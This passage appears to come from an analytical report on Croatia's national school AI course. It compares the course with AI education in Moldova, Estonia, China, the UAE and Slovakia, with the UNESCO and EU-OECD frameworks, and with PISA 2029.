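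The School of the Future was free for schools because companies paid for it, including the phone operator A1, a bank and an insurer. It took five months to develop and gave pupils access to working engineers, which CARNET doesn't promise in its course. But the sponsors could decide how many schools to accept, and they turned away about three out of four. The programme also centred on one product, the chatbot, and was partly meant to interest pupils in technology careers. CARNET added a public course that any school can join, with a part for each year and much more on false information, privacy and bias.

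### What would count as first

Whether Croatia was first depends on which countries count as the region. In Croatian news, "the region" usually means the countries of the former Yugoslavia, which did not include Moldova. If the region means south-eastern Europe, it has to include Moldova, which was almost four years earlier than Croatia. Both countries belong to the South-East European Cooperation Process, a forum of south-eastern European governments. If the region means central Europe, it has to include Austria, which was on UNESCO's list in 2022.

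| Meaning of "first" | Earliest known case |
|---|---|
| National AI subject in south-eastern Europe | Moldova, 2020 |
| AI in the official curriculum of a former Yugoslav country | Serbia, by 2022 |
| National AI programme in Croatian schools, public or private | School of the Future, 2021 |
| Separate state AI course for primary and secondary schools in the former Yugoslavia | Probably Croatia, 2024 |
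| AI teaching for every pupil | Not Croatia |

Croatia could also claim to have the most complete separate course, since no other country in the comparison is known to have one with eight yearly parts. But Slovakia's amendment for general secondary schools took effect on the day CARNET finished its set, and Slovakia's rules also apply to pupils who did not choose to learn about AI.

The officials' "among the earliest" is easier to defend than "first".

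### Estonia, China and the United Arab Emirates

Estonia began by giving pupils and teachers free access to leading AI applications and teaching them to use these wisely, through a programme called AI Leap set up by the president, the state and private companies (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, 2025). The programme started in 2025/26 with years 10 and 11 in general schools. According to its timetable, AI Leap planned to reach 20,000 pupils and 4,700 teachers in that first phase, and to add 10,000 new year 10 pupils, 28,000 vocational pupils and 2,000 vocational teachers in autumn 2026. Eurydice reported in November 2026 that the expansion across general and vocational schools was taking place that school year.

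If the plan holds, about 58,000 Estonian pupils will have access to an AI tool. That is more than ten times as many as took the Croatian course in 2025/26, though Estonia has about a third of Croatia's population. But having an account is different from taking a course, because a pupil could use the tool all year to write essays and learn nothing about how it works.

The Estonian organisers tried to prevent this by starting with teachers, who received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025, before their pupils got access. Teachers also met in groups at their schools to compare what worked. Apolitical reported that 71% of teachers had activated their accounts by March 2026, up from 59% in December. More than a quarter had still not done so after seven months, despite free tools and organised support. CARNET should expect similar uptake when it launches its learning assistant.

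China and the United Arab Emirates have made AI lessons compulsory. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give every pupil at least eight AI lessons a year, either separately or within subjects such as information technology and science. Other Chinese cities and provinces set their own requirements, and much of the country has fewer specialist teachers than Beijing. The national education ministry wants AI to be generally taught in primary and secondary schools by 2030.

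The United Arab Emirates' education ministry announced AI as a formal subject for the 2025–26 school year (Rasheed, *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum in new academic year*). State schools would teach it from kindergarten to year 12, within an existing subject on computing and design so that the school day would not get longer.

Beijing requires at least eight AI lessons a year, while Croatia offers up to 35, but only to pupils who volunteer. In 2025/26, 5,455 Croatian pupils could have had up to 35 lessons each, or about 191,000 in total. Averaged over the roughly 230,000 pupils in the recommended years, that is about 0.8 lessons per pupil, a tenth of Beijing's minimum.

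These figures measure teaching time, not how much students learn. A class of 45 that listens to eight lectures may learn less than a class that spends three lessons training a classifier.

### UNESCO's framework

Lorena Barić of CroAI told Hina that Croatia now had a chance to develop skills in line with international guidelines such as UNESCO's.

UNESCO published its AI competency framework for students in September 2024. It has twelve competencies, in four strands with three levels each: understand, apply and create. The levels are not tied to ages, so a sixteen-year-old who has never studied AI would begin at the first level, as would an eleven-year-old.

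| UNESCO strand | What pupils should learn | How well the Croatian documents cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Keep people in control and responsible, and act as citizens in a society with AI | Well, especially human oversight |
| Ethics of AI | Use AI safely and take ethics into account when designing it | Well for use, less for design |
| AI techniques and applications | Understand data and algorithms, apply them, and create AI tools | Well for data and use, but pupils need not write code |
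| AI system design | Define a problem, plan a system, then test and improve it | Partly, mostly in the last two years |

Croatia's curriculum matches UNESCO's aims most closely in teaching pupils to judge AI and least closely in teaching them to build it. UNESCO wants pupils at the highest level to create or adapt AI tools and to improve a system after feedback from its users. The school chatbot would give a Croatian team some practice in this, though pupils can meet the outcome with a ready-made tool. Moldovan pupils, who have 19 lessons of Python, should be better prepared than Croatian pupils to build AI but less prepared to judge it.

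CARNET published the first edition of the curriculum in April 2024, five months before UNESCO published its framework, so the similarities between them cannot come from the finished framework. They are probably there because people who design AI lessons tend to worry about the same things.

### The framework of the Commission and the OECD

The European Commission and the OECD presented their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. It includes classroom activities in which pupils interact with AI, create with it, manage it, and shape and understand it (Federalna's *EU i OECD predstavili okvir za pripremu učenika za doba vještačke inteligencije* (2026)). A draft with 22 competences had been available since May 2025.

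The Croatian course covers interacting with AI and creating with it from the first year. Managing AI requires pupils to decide which work to give to it and which to do themselves, as Croatian pupils do when they plan their own use of AI. The exercises with training data fit best under shaping AI, because a pupil who has spoiled a classifier with bad pictures has seen that people's choices determine what it does.

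CARNET's second edition came out two months before the final framework, so it could not have used the final version. The document for secondary years 3 and 4 came out three months after the framework, which left little time to use it. The next revision could sensibly start by comparing all the Croatian documents with the final framework, outcome by outcome.

Neither framework requires a country to teach anything or sets a number of hours, so a ministry can quite easily bring its documents into line with both. Getting pupils to learn what is in them is harder, especially in Croatia, where a teacher may skip any learning outcome.

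### What PISA 2029 will test

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029, alongside reading, mathematics and science. Pupils will work in a simulated online environment with a search tool, social media and generative AI. The OECD wants to find out whether they can judge the content's credibility and quality, and use such tools sensibly and ethically. A pupil might have to research a topic, compare a chatbot's answer with other sources and decide what to pass on.

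This is much closer to what Croatian pupils practise in Domain B than to Moldova's Python lessons.

But if Croatia takes part, its average will be almost useless for judging the course. Most of its pupils in the test will be in the first year of secondary school, and the earliest document they could have used in regular lessons is the one for primary year 6, in 2025/26, which leaves four school years. If a different 2.4% of pupils take the course each year, just under 10% will have taken it before the test. If it improves their results by 0.3 standard deviations, the modest effect assumed for a trial, the national average would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is about the normal sampling error in a PISA average.

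Croatia's result in 2029 would therefore mostly reflect what pupils learned in other lessons, at home and from using AI, so a poor result would not show that the course had failed. Slovakia is teaching all its pupils, so its average is more likely to show an effect, if its teachers have actually started by then.
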